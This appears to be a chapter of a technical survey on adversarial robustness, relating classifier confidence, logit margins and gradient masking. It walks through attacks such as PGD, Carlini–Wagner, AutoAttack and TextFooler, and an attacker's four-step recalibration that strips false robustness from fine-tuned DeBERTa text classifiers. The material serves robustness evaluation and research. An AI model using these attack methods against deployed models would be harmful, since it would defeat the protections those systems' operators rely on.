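The linear calculation generalises. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a lower bound on the distance for any classifier whose logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are continuously differentiable functions of the input. If the model predicts class $c$ at $x$, no perturbation $\delta$ changes the prediction as long as

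$$\|\delta\|_p \le \max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{u\in B_p(x,R)}\|\nabla f_c(u)-\nabla f_j(u)\|_q}\right\}.$$

Here $B_p(x,R)$ is the ball of radius $R$ around $x$, and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. An $\ell_2$ budget has $q = 2$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget has $q = 1$, which is why the weights 3 and 4 added up to 7 above.

The proof considers the gap $f_c - f_j$ between class $c$ and a rival $j$ along a straight line. The prediction can't switch to $j$ until this gap reaches zero, and the gap can't shrink faster than its steepest slope along the line. The attacker therefore has to move at least the gap divided by that slope. The slope is only known inside the ball of radius $R$, so the guarantee can't extend beyond $R$. Suppose the gap is 5, and the slope is at most 6 within a radius of 0.7 but reaches 10 within a radius of 1. The smaller ball gives the better guarantee,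 min(0.7, 5/6) = 0.7, compared with min(1, 5/10) = 0.5 for the larger one.

Each rival class has its own slope, so the class with the second-highest score may not be the closest. A rival with a gap of 2 and a slope of 1 is at a distance of 2, but one with a gap of 3 and a slope of 6 is at a distance of only 0.5. Dividing the logit margin by the largest slope is simpler and still gives a valid lower bound on the distance, though a weaker one (2/6 ≈ 0.33 here).

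Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies both the gaps and the slopes by that constant, so the bound stays the same for every $R$. A larger margin therefore guarantees nothing by itself, because the bound depends on the margin relative to the slope.

Hein and Andriushchenko show that the bound is exact for linear classifiers. For a neural network, the real distance may be much larger. They use local slopes because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and a global slope would reflect only the transitions. In their experiments, the bounds on local slopes were up to 8 times smaller than the bounds on global slopes. They used a smooth approximation of ReLU because standard ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative jumps.

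The measured slope also depends on where in the network it is taken. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that adding a softmax to a small trained network shrank its measured slope dramatically, although softmax never changes the predicted class. Estimating the slope from gradients at random points is also risky. Goodfellow warned that when units saturate and their gradients round to zero, this estimate makes a fragile model look extremely robust.

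### How saturated confidence hides adversarial examples

With more than two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y).$$

The loss gradient with respect to the input has one term for each wrong class, which points towards that class and is weighted by its probability. When the true class has a probability close to 1, all these weights are close to 0.

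Scaling up a network's logits can shrink the gradient, which defeats an attack whose progress depends on the gradient's length. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives defensive distillation as an example. Training at a temperature of 100 and testing at 1 makes the logits about 100 times larger, and L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that some early attacks used, stops because the gradient is almost zero. Dividing the logits by 100 is one way to fix that attack. Another attack, JSMA, failed on distilled networks even after this division, so the scale of the logits doesn't explain every failed attack on distillation.

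FGSM and $\ell_\infty$ PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, and Croce and Hein divide the gradient by its length for $\ell_2$ attacks. In the linear example, rescaling does not change either sign. A step of 0.8 in each coordinate lowers the original score by 5.6, from 5 to −0.6, and the rescaled score by 22.4, from 20 to −2.4. Both attacks succeed, even though one gradient is about 800,000 times shorter than the other.

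Rounding eventually stops these attacks too. In single precision (32-bit), a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to 1, which happens at a logit margin of about 17 in a two-class model. The term for the true class, $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$, then drops out of the computed gradient. The terms for the other classes remain until their probabilities fall below about 10⁻³⁸, at a margin of about 87. Between these two margins, the computed gradient is incomplete and may point in a poor direction. Above the second, the gradient and its sign are exactly zero, so the attack doesn't change the image. In half precision, the true-class term disappears at a margin of about 8.

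*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports the same network's outputs for two similar-looking marks. For one mark, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient was zero. For the other, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, the smaller probability was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was nonzero.

A random start doesn't reliably help, because the gradient can be zero at the new point too, but dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss does. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) recalculate the constant at every step. They divide the logits by the current margin and multiply them by a number $t$, chosen to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible relative to rounding error. For two classes, the best $t$ satisfies $t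 = 1 + e^{-t}$, which gives about 1.28. In the linear example, the gradient then has length 0.28 whether or not the scores are multiplied by 4.

Scale also affects the direction of the gradient when there are several wrong classes, even without rounding. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds one rival's by 2 and another's by 3. The rivals' weights in the gradient are in the ratio $e^{-2} : e^{-3}$, or 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes this to about 22,000 to 1, so the gradient barely depends on the second rival, which may be the closer one. Dividing them by 10 makes the weights almost equal, so the gradient depends on both. Rescaling can therefore change the result of a sign-based attack before any gradient vanishes, but only when there are more than two classes.

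Low confidence, like high confidence, can make a model look more robust than it is. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that networks trained at high temperatures resisted ordinary PGD, which pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, but not attacks aimed at one class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) strengthened PGD against one defence by multiplying the logits by 10. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) found that rescaling the logits by factors from 10⁻³ to 10³ clearly changed accuracy under PGD.

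Black-box attacks that use the model's probabilities have a similar weakness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how a very low or very high temperature at test time can disrupt an attacker's search. As a defence, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random positive number so that the attacker's objective fluctuates. Neither method changes the distance to the boundary, and an attack that uses only the predicted labels would be unaffected.

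### Attack losses that ignore scale

An alternative is the Carlini–Wagner loss, $-z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$, which leaves out the softmax. It is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. Its gradient doesn't shrink as confidence rises. Multiplying the logits by 4 multiplies this gradient by 4 without changing its signs, although Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still cause numerical problems.

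Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale completely:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{m}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $m$ is the logit margin, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and −1, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = −1/3. Doubling the logits gives −2/6, which is the same, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing either. A confident model and a rescaled, less confident copy therefore give the attacker the same loss and, apart from rounding, the same gradient.

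AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss with nine different target classes, which helps when the class with the second-highest score isn't the closest. The targeted version replaces the denominator with $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2$, so it needs at least four classes. With two classes, the original version also fails because there is no third logit. Dividing by the only difference between logits would give a ratio that is always 1 or −1, with zero gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot* therefore keeps only the numerator, which is again the Carlini–Wagner loss.

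The loss used in an attack can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 79.12% for one CIFAR-10 network with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. For most of the other CIFAR-10 models they tested with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the two results differed by at most about three percentage points. In Croce and Hein's comparison of 43 models, Auto-PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss gave an average robust accuracy of 49.46%, within a percentage point of the DLR result. Most of the DLR loss's advantage over cross-entropy therefore probably came from omitting the softmax rather than from exact scale invariance.

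FAB, another part of AutoAttack, uses gradients of logit differences. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits by any positive factor does not change FAB's output. None of these methods fixes gradients that are unhelpful for other reasons. Against one classifier with a discontinuous output, Auto-PGD left accuracy at about 32% with either cross-entropy or the Carlini–Wagner loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and 10 restarts.

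### When higher confidence does mean more distance

An increase in confidence brings a larger guaranteed distance only if margins grow faster than slopes. The next table compares five linear models at the same input, (1, 0.5). The models have no constant term, so each has the same margin and distance at the mirror-image input (−1, −0.5) in the other class, and none gains on one class at the expense of the other.

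| Weights | Margin | Slope ($\ell_2$) | Confidence | Distance ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 1.00 |
| (12, 16) | 20 | 20.0 | ≈ 1 | 1.00 |
| (4, 2) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.993 | 1.12 |
| (8, 4) | 10 | 8.9 | 0.99995 | 1.12 |
| (2, 16) | 10 | 16.1 | 0.99995 | 0.62 |

Changing the weights from (3, 4) to (4, 2) makes the model more robust without changing its loss or confidence. Changing them from (3, 4) to (8, 4) raises both the confidence and the distance to an error, because the margin doubles while the slope grows by only 79%. The weights (2, 16) give the same confidence as (8, 4), but their slope is more than three times that of (3, 4), so the distance is much shorter.

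Limiting how fast a network's output can change ties its confidence to distance. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) studies networks whose output can't change by more than the input does. In a two-class model of this kind with a single score, a score of 5 guarantees that the decision boundary is at least 5 away. Such a network can't reach zero cross-entropy, because the scores of two inputs a distance $D$ apart can differ by at most $D$. If the inputs belong to different classes, the network can't give both a margin above $D/2$. Converting confidence to distance also requires knowing the scale of the score. If the score is multiplied by 5 before the probability is computed, the same confidence guarantees only a fifth of the distance. Tuning this factor let a small network with this limit reach 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

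Ordinary networks have no cap. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, enlarging all the logits always lowers the training loss, so training can raise confidence this way without increasing any distance. (Rescaling can also change how flat a minimum looks, which complicates the theory of training noise.)

Test loss also doesn't measure slopes in directions where the data don't vary. Ma and colleagues show this with a linear regression model whose inputs are nonzero only in the first of $d$ coordinates. Gradient descent learns the first weight perfectly but leaves the others at their random initial values, because their gradients are zero on every training sample. The loss on the whole data distribution is zero, yet an attacker can shift the output by changing the unused coordinates. With 3,071 unused coordinates, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and an $\ell_\infty$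 budget of 0.031, the shift is about 1.5. Sampling noise or masking wouldn't change these weights, since both only reweight gradients that are already zero.

Within a single network, confidence may still help identify the more fragile inputs. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the boundary. It measures this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match. But rescaling the logits leaves both orders unchanged, so even a perfect correlation in each of two networks wouldn't show which is more robust.

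The algebra allows all five models in the table, and which one a training method produces depends on how it changes both margins and slopes. If backdrop raised confidence from 0.993 to 0.99995, the distance to an error could have grown from 1 to 1.12 or shrunk to 0.62, with the same test loss in either case.

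## Experiments that change confidence directly

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, the best-known defence that works by changing a network's confidence. They trained a network at a high temperature on another network's output probabilities, then ran it at a temperature of 1, which made it extremely confident. The success rate of their attack on one network fell from about 95% to 0.5%.

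Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016. Their attack, which uses the logits instead of the probabilities, had a 100% success rate on both distilled and ordinary networks. Raising the distillation temperature also didn't increase the distance to the adversarial examples they found. But distillation changes the training labels as well as the confidence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

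### Changing only the temperature of a finished model

A cleaner experiment changes only the temperature of a trained network. Raina, Tan and colleagues did this for text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model, to label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. It classified 89.0% of the test reviews correctly, with a mean confidence of 97.1%. Lowering the temperature raised the mean confidence to 99.98% without changing any predictions.

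They then ran standard attacks on both versions. An attack on text can't shift each word by a small ε, so it makes discrete edits under rules that keep the new text similar to the old. TextFooler ranks the words by how much each one affects the model's output, then replaces them in that order with similar words until the prediction changes. DeepWordBug edits characters. When the temperature fell, accuracy appeared to rise from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug.

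None of this gain was real, and an attacker can remove it in four steps.

1. Collect some labelled texts and the model's logits on them.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those texts.
3. Divide the logits by this temperature and attack the rescaled copy.
4. Submit the altered texts to the original model.

Every text that fools the copy also fools the original. After this recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8% again. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

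| Model | Mean confidence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 89.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, low temperature | 99.98 | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary, high temperature | 50.0 | 89.0 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 32.2 | 31.5 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 88.6 | 47.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
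| PGD training | 97.6 | 88.2 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| DDi training | 99.97 | 87.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 22.9 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the false gain to how the attack ranks words. TextFooler's word rankings for the ordinary and overconfident versions of the same model had an average correlation of only 0.29. This seems odd at first, because a lower temperature shouldn't change which word matters most in a two-class model. The probability of the predicted class is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where $m$ is the logit margin and $T$ the temperature, and it always rises with $m$.

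Rounding probably accounts for the difference. Suppose a review has a margin of 6, deleting one word lowers it to 5, and deleting a different word instead lowers it to 3. At a temperature of 1, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.993 or 0.953, so the second word matters more. At a temperature of 0.1, the margins become 60, 50 and 30. All three probabilities round to exactly 1 in single precision, so the attack can't rank the two words.

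The high-temperature version has a similar problem at the other end of the confidence range. Its mean confidence was 50.00007%, and single precision has only about a dozen numbers between that value and one half. Its false gain was smaller, but recalibration did not remove it. Mean confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards, so the optimiser had failed to find a useful temperature. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature that made DeepWordBug most successful on validation data, which brought accuracy back down to 17.8% under TextFooler and 22.0% under DeepWordBug.

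The ordinary model was also overconfident, with confidence about eight points above its accuracy. Recalibration lowered its mean confidence from 97% to about 90%, but its accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 17.8%. Raising mean confidence to 99.98%, however, made the attack look three times less effective. If backdrop raised mean confidence by only a few points, this kind of masking would probably matter little, unless the probabilities for many individual images rounded to 1.

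The illusory gain in robustness varied by dataset. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes, the low temperature raised apparent accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 31.6% to 84.8%. On Twitter messages labeled with six emotions, apparent accuracy rose from 5.8% to 16.6%.

### Training methods that produce extreme confidence by accident

This result can occur even when nobody adjusts the temperature. Raina and colleagues found it while adapting Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a form of adversarial training, from images to text. DDi appeared to roughly triple accuracy under the TextFooler attack, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after recalibration.

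The overconfidence came from gradient normalisation, a step that divides the whole weight gradient by its length at every update. Removing this step lowered the DDi model's mean confidence from 99.97% to 97.0%, and adding it to ordinary training raised confidence from 97.1% to 99.96%. With gradient clipping instead, confidence was 97.0%. Clipping therefore did not cause overconfidence here, although Gomes found signs of gradient masking in an image classifier trained with clipped gradients.

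The paper doesn't explain why normalisation has this effect, but a plausible reason is that it gives batches with no errors as much influence as batches full of them. Training used batches of eight texts, and late in training many of these contain no errors, so their gradients are tiny before normalisation. The easiest way to lower the loss on texts that are already classified correctly is to enlarge their logits. Backdrop also rescales gradients, but its factor $N/K$ depends on how many elements survive the mask, not on the gradient's length, so it wouldn't inflate small gradients in this way.

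Transferring adversarial examples from another model, a common check for masking, would have revealed only part of the problem. With TextFooler, the DDi model's accuracy was 52.5% on texts that had fooled the ordinary model, slightly below the 56.5% under direct attack but far above the 18.4% after recalibration. With a third attack, BAE, accuracy was higher on the transferred texts (48.9%) than under direct attack (39.2%), so the check would have shown no sign of masking.

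A model's gain can also be partly real and partly false, so that some of it remains after recalibration. The DDi results above come from training with three attack steps per example. After training with seven steps, accuracy under a fourth attack, PWWS, was 40.1% before recalibration and 31.2% after it, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary model. The results before recalibration varied a lot between training runs.

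While developing SOAR, a penalty on the approximate worst-case loss near each image, Ma and colleagues found that their networks became extremely confident. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 was 99.99% when they evaluated the penalty at the original image and 99.98% when they started from a random nearby point. High confidence flattens the loss around the image, so the network could reduce the penalty without moving the decision boundary. Both versions were vulnerable to black-box attacks, and they suggest treating highly confident predictions as a possible sign of gradient masking.

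*Busting the Paper Ballot* found extreme confidence after ordinary training. The task was to decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is blank or filled, and the basic dataset had 42,679 small greyscale images. The task is so easy that most of the networks classified at least 99.9% of validation images correctly, and larger logits kept reducing the cross-entropy loss. On the first step of PGD, the input gradient of a ResNet-20 was exactly zero on all 1,000 test images. The gradient was also exactly zero for a small convolutional network on all 500 filled bubbles, but never for a linear support vector machine.

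Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the ResNet-20 at 100% accuracy even at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image completely, because the network's gradients were useless to that attack. Using the difference between the two logits as the loss reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. Even under this stronger attack, the network was hard to fool with small changes, and it still classified 99.5% of images correctly at 16/255 and 92.1% at 32/255.

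The result changed when the researchers added 423,703 artificial marks near the border between blank and filled. A ResNet-20 trained on this larger dataset had zero gradients on only 179 of 1,000 test images, yet the logit-difference attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255. The cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 16.8% at that budget and 64.7% at 16/255, even though a larger budget can only help an attacker. The network with more zero gradients was therefore more robust. The extra marks probably moved the decision boundary closer to ordinary bubbles, a change that would not be visible in either network's confidence.

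### A gain that survives recalibration

Training at a high temperature changes the weights, unlike lowering the temperature afterwards. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 during training on Rotten Tomatoes and removed the division at test time. This resembles defensive distillation without the first network. They used normalised gradients, so the fair comparison is with the normalised ordinary model in the table above.

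Accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% before recalibration and 26.8% after, compared with 18.8% for training at a temperature of 1. About four fifths of the apparent gain was therefore false, but eight points remained. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 21.1% to 35.2% after recalibration, while clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. Two related language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each gained about six points under TextFooler when trained at a temperature of 100.

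The loss function shows why this training enlarges margins. For two classes, a text with margin $m$ contributes a gradient of size

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1-p}{T}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, $1-p$ is 0.5 for a text on the boundary and 0.0067 for a text with a margin of 5, so training pushes the first about 75 times harder. At a temperature of 200, the values are 0.5 and 0.494, so training pushes easy texts almost as hard as difficult ones. The factor $1/T$ shrinks every gradient equally, and normalisation cancels this. Normalisation isn't responsible for the robustness, since accuracy under TextFooler was also 26.9% without it, although clean accuracy dropped to 85.1%.

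Larger margins help only if they grow faster than the slope, as the linear examples showed. Raina and colleagues measured the range between the largest and smallest logit and found that it grew substantially at a training temperature of 100. They didn't measure the slope, whose equivalent for text would be how much of the margin the most damaging permitted edit removes. If the margin and slope had grown by the same factor, recalibration should have returned accuracy to about 18.8%. Accuracy stayed at 26.8%, which suggests that the margin grew faster.

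The other possibility is that recalibration left some masking in place. The reported results for high-temperature training use the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy, not the direct search that worked better on the underconfident model. Texts transferred from the ordinary model were less effective than the direct attack, leaving accuracy at 46.9% under TextFooler. That check gives no sign of masking, but it was also weak on the DDi model. Margin growth still more likely explains most of the gain on Rotten Tomatoes, because results improved under all four attacks.

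It is much less clear that the method works in general. The next table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration, with the lowest and highest results among the tested training temperatures above 1.

| Dataset | Classes | Training texts | Temperature 1 | Lowest at a higher temperature | Highest at a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2 | 8,530 | 18.8 | 23.1 (at 20) | 26.8 (at 200) |
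| CoLA (grammar) | 2 | 8,550 | 5.4 | 9.0 (at 100) | 9.2 (at 10) |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | 3,670 | 38.8 | 31.9 (at 50) | 43.9 (at 10) |
| QNLI (question answering) | 2 | 105,000 | 20.7 | 18.9 (at 10) | 23.5 (at 50) |
| Twitter emotions | 6 | 16,000 | 6.5 | 6.4 (at 20) | 11.8 (at 200) |
| AGNews | 4 | 96,000 | 29.5 | 23.5 (at 20) | 29.1 (at 1.5) |
| AGNews, reduced | 4 | 10,000 | 32.3 | 30.3 (at 100) | 38.3 (at 10 and 20) |

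Only Rotten Tomatoes and CoLA improved at every higher temperature. The differences on QNLI and MRPC are small enough that they could easily come from variation between training runs. The best result on Twitter emotions came with a seven-point drop in clean accuracy. With the full AGNews dataset, robustness fell as the temperature rose, but with only 10,000 of the training texts, it improved at moderate temperatures. Raina and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Dataset size evidently matters, but QNLI is even larger than AGNews and showed no clear decline.

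The results on images are also less encouraging. Carlini and Wagner found no benefit from higher distillation temperatures, and image classifiers trained at high temperatures remained vulnerable to attacks aimed at a specific class. That can't explain the gain on Rotten Tomatoes, because with two classes, every attack aims at the only wrong class. But the weakness makes it risky to assume the gain would carry over to a ten-class problem such as CIFAR-10.

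### Training for lower confidence

Label smoothing lowers confidence by changing the training labels. Instead of giving the true class a probability of 1, it uses $1-\delta$ and divides the remaining $\delta$ equally among the other $N-1$ classes. A network that fits these labels exactly has a logit margin of

$$m = \log\frac{(1-\delta)(N-1)}{\delta}.$$

With ten classes, label smoothing sets a target logit margin of 4.4 for $\delta = 0.1$ and only 1.1 for $\delta = 0.75$. Exceeding this target raises the training loss, which removes the usual incentive for unlimited confidence. Label smoothing sets no target for how steeply the margin changes with the input, so it could increase or reduce the distance to an error.

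Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, showed that label smoothing can also mask gradients. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a simple form of adversarial training. For each image, they added uniform noise of up to six times the perturbation budget of 8/255, took one FGSM step, moved the result back inside the budget, and trained on it with smoothed labels. Without smoothing, the network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was about 0%. With smoothing at $\delta = 0.75$, it was about 75%, and clean accuracy remained high.

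The masking depended on combining label smoothing with one-step training. PGD easily fooled the network given the same one-step training without smoothing. When Naseer and colleagues kept the smoothing but trained with ten attack steps instead of one, the false robustness shrank considerably. This experiment does not show that label smoothing alone makes PGD fail, or that every network with low confidence has masked gradients.

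Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiment. They argue that smoothed labels always reduce the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit, which they write as $\sigma_i - y_i$, with $\sigma_i$ the predicted probability and $y_i$ the label. This isn't so for the true class. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.9, the gradient is −0.1 with an ordinary label and 0.65 with a smoothed label of 0.25. The attacker can also use ordinary labels, whatever labels the defender used in training.

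Another possible explanation is that the attack on a heavily smoothed network pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, in directions that can partly cancel. With $\delta = 0.75$, a perfectly fitted network gives the true class a probability of 0.25 and each of the nine others about 0.083, so the cross-entropy gradient weights all nine wrong classes equally. Nothing has rounded to zero here, so rescaling the logits solves a different problem than it does in the ballot classifiers.

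Naseer and colleagues connect the experiment to several published defences that used strong label smoothing. These defences generally passed the usual tests for gradient masking, but lost a lot of accuracy under an attack that combines the target's gradients with search directions from a second, unmasked network. The attack uses both because examples computed on the second network alone don't transfer well enough to the target.

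In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) argue much more broadly that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable. They recommend strong weight decay or low-precision weights to limit what a model can represent far from its training data. Their main evidence comes from images that contain no real object, which they made by changing random noise over 100 steps to raise the probability of a chosen class. Networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 assigned these images to the chosen class with 100% confidence, whichever class it was.

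Both ordinary networks and the PGD-trained networks released by Madry and colleagues classified optimised noise with high confidence. The PGD-trained networks were far more robust to small perturbations, so this confidence did not distinguish vulnerable models from robust ones. Galloway and colleagues see the high confidence as evidence of a wider weakness in adversarial training. They also found that adding the same constant to every pixel could greatly reduce the PGD-trained networks' accuracy, particularly when the change exceeded the perturbation budget used in training. That is a reasonable objection to how researchers choose budgets, but it doesn't show that lower confidence makes small perturbations less effective.

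Another of their experiments used logistic regression to tell handwritten threes from sevens. They varied the precision of the weights from 1 to 32 bits and trained some models on adversarial examples. The model with the highest test accuracy was the most vulnerable to attack. This shows that test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, but the experiment didn't test confidence. Weight decay that only rescaled such a model would lower its confidence without making it more robust, so any gain in robustness must come from changing the direction of the weights or the constant term.

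### Confidence in robust and ordinary networks

In at least one direct comparison, a robust image classifier was less confident than an ordinary one. Ma and colleagues measured a mean confidence of 98.1% for an ordinary ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 test images and 70.3% after PGD adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 92.5% for the ordinary network and 80.6% for the adversarially trained one, so the ordinary network was overconfident and the adversarially trained one underconfident. At a budget of 8/255, the ordinary network classified only 0.1% of images correctly under PGD, while the adversarially trained network classified 39.0% correctly even under the targeted version of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

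Adversarial training probably lowers confidence because it minimises cross-entropy on attacked images, many of which the network gets wrong. This loss sets the scale of the logits, and large logits would make it very high on the misclassified images. On clean images, which are easier, the same scale gives confidence that is too low. In the text experiments, where adversarial training brought much smaller gains, no such difference appeared. DeBERTa had a mean confidence of 97.6% after PGD training and 97.1% after ordinary training.

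The final version of SOAR, which evaluates the penalty one PGD step away from each image, breaks the pattern on images too. Its mean confidence on clean images was 97.7%, slightly below that of the ordinary network. At 8/255, it kept 53.4% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, better than the adversarially trained network's 41.6%, but its accuracy fell to 18.3% with the targeted DLR loss. The gap between the two losses was 35 percentage points for SOAR and less than three for adversarial training. Ma and colleagues suggest overfitting to cross-entropy attacks and partial gradient masking as possible reasons. So although extreme confidence is a good reason to suspect masking, normal confidence doesn't rule it out.

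These comparisons can't show that confidence raises or lowers robustness, because adversarial training, SOAR and label smoothing also change the learned function. Of these interventions, only adjusting a finished model's temperature changes confidence alone, and it has no effect on robustness.

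## What theory says training noise does to the learned function

Training noise could make a network more robust if noisy updates favour functions that change slowly with the input. The slope would then fall relative to the margin, whether or not confidence changed. Ma and Ying (2021) make this argument for mini-batch SGD in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. They first show that noise limits how strongly the output on a training sample can depend on the weights. They then use the structure of the first layer to derive a limit on how strongly the output can depend on the input.

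### Where noisy updates can settle

Ma and Ying assume squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(f(x_i, W) - y_i)^2$, and a solution $W^*$ that fits every training sample exactly. They work out when SGD would stay near such a solution after a small displacement, a property called linear stability.

The calculation is short for a network with one weight. Let $a_i$ be the derivative of the output on sample $i$ with respect to that weight. If the weight is off by $w$, the error on sample $i$ is about $a_i w$. A step on that sample alone, with learning rate $\eta$, multiplies the displacement by $1 - \eta a_i^2$. For the squared displacement not to grow on average, the derivatives must satisfy

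$$\eta \cdot \mathrm{mean}(a_i^4) \le 2 \cdot \mathrm{mean}(a_i^2).$$

Full-batch gradient descent only needs $\eta \cdot \mathrm{mean}(a_i^2) \le 2$.

Suppose $a_i^2$ for two training samples is 1 and 1 at one solution, and 0 and 2 at another. At a learning rate of 1.5, full-batch gradient descent multiplies the displacement from either solution by −0.5 at each step, so it converges. SGD with batches of one also converges at the first solution. At the second, it multiplies the displacement by 1 or −2, depending on the sample, so the squared displacement grows by an average factor of 2.5 per step and SGD moves away. The noise therefore rules out the solution where the model's output on one sample depends much more strongly on the weight than its output on the other.

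For networks with many weights, Ma and Ying prove that a stable solution satisfies

$$\mathrm{mean}_i\left(a_{i,j}^{2k}\right) \le \frac{2}{\eta} \left(\frac{2B}{\eta}\right)^{k-1},$$

where the mean is over the $n$ training samples, $B$ is the batch size, and $a_{i,j}$ is the derivative of the output on sample $i$ with respect to weight $j$. The order $k$ says which moment of the displacement has to stay bounded; $k = 2$ corresponds to the squared displacement above.

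For $k = 1$, the right-hand side is $2/\eta$, which doesn't depend on the batch size. Full-batch gradient descent has the same limit, so the limit comes from the learning rate and not from noise. Batch size matters for $k \ge 2$, and it mainly affects outliers. At $k = 2$ the limit is $4B/\eta^2$. With 50,000 samples and a batch size of 20, the first-order limit allows a single $a_{i,j}^2$ to reach $100{,}000/\eta$, but the second-order limit allows only $2{,}000/\eta$.

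### From weight gradients to input gradients

The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so changing the input slightly has the same effect as some small change to the first-layer weights. Write the network as $f(x, W) = \tilde f(W_1 x, W_2)$, where $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $W_2$ stands for all the other weights. If $u$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the product $W_1 x$, the chain rule gives

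$$\nabla_{W_1} f = u x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top u.$$

The first gradient has length $\|u\|_2 \|x\|_2$, and the second has length at most $\|W_1\|_2 \|u\|_2$, where $\|W_1\|_2$ is the most that $W_1$ can stretch any vector. Combining the two and averaging over the training data gives

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_x f(x_i, W^*)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1^*\|_2^2}{\min_i \|x_i\|_2^2} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_W f(x_i, W^*)\|_2^2.$$

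The left side is the average squared input gradient. The last factor on the right is the average squared weight gradient. When the model fits the training data exactly, this factor equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the training loss's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. The sum is small at a flat minimum, where the loss changes little when the weights move slightly.

For example, if an image has length 10, $\|W_1\|_2$ is 2 and the first-layer weight gradient has length 5, the input gradient has length at most 2/10 × 5 = 1. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.1 can then change the output by at most about 0.1. With squared loss, an exact fit also makes every output equal to its label, so the outputs cannot grow to offset this limit. This fixes the margin, so a smaller slope means a longer distance to an error, at least to first order.

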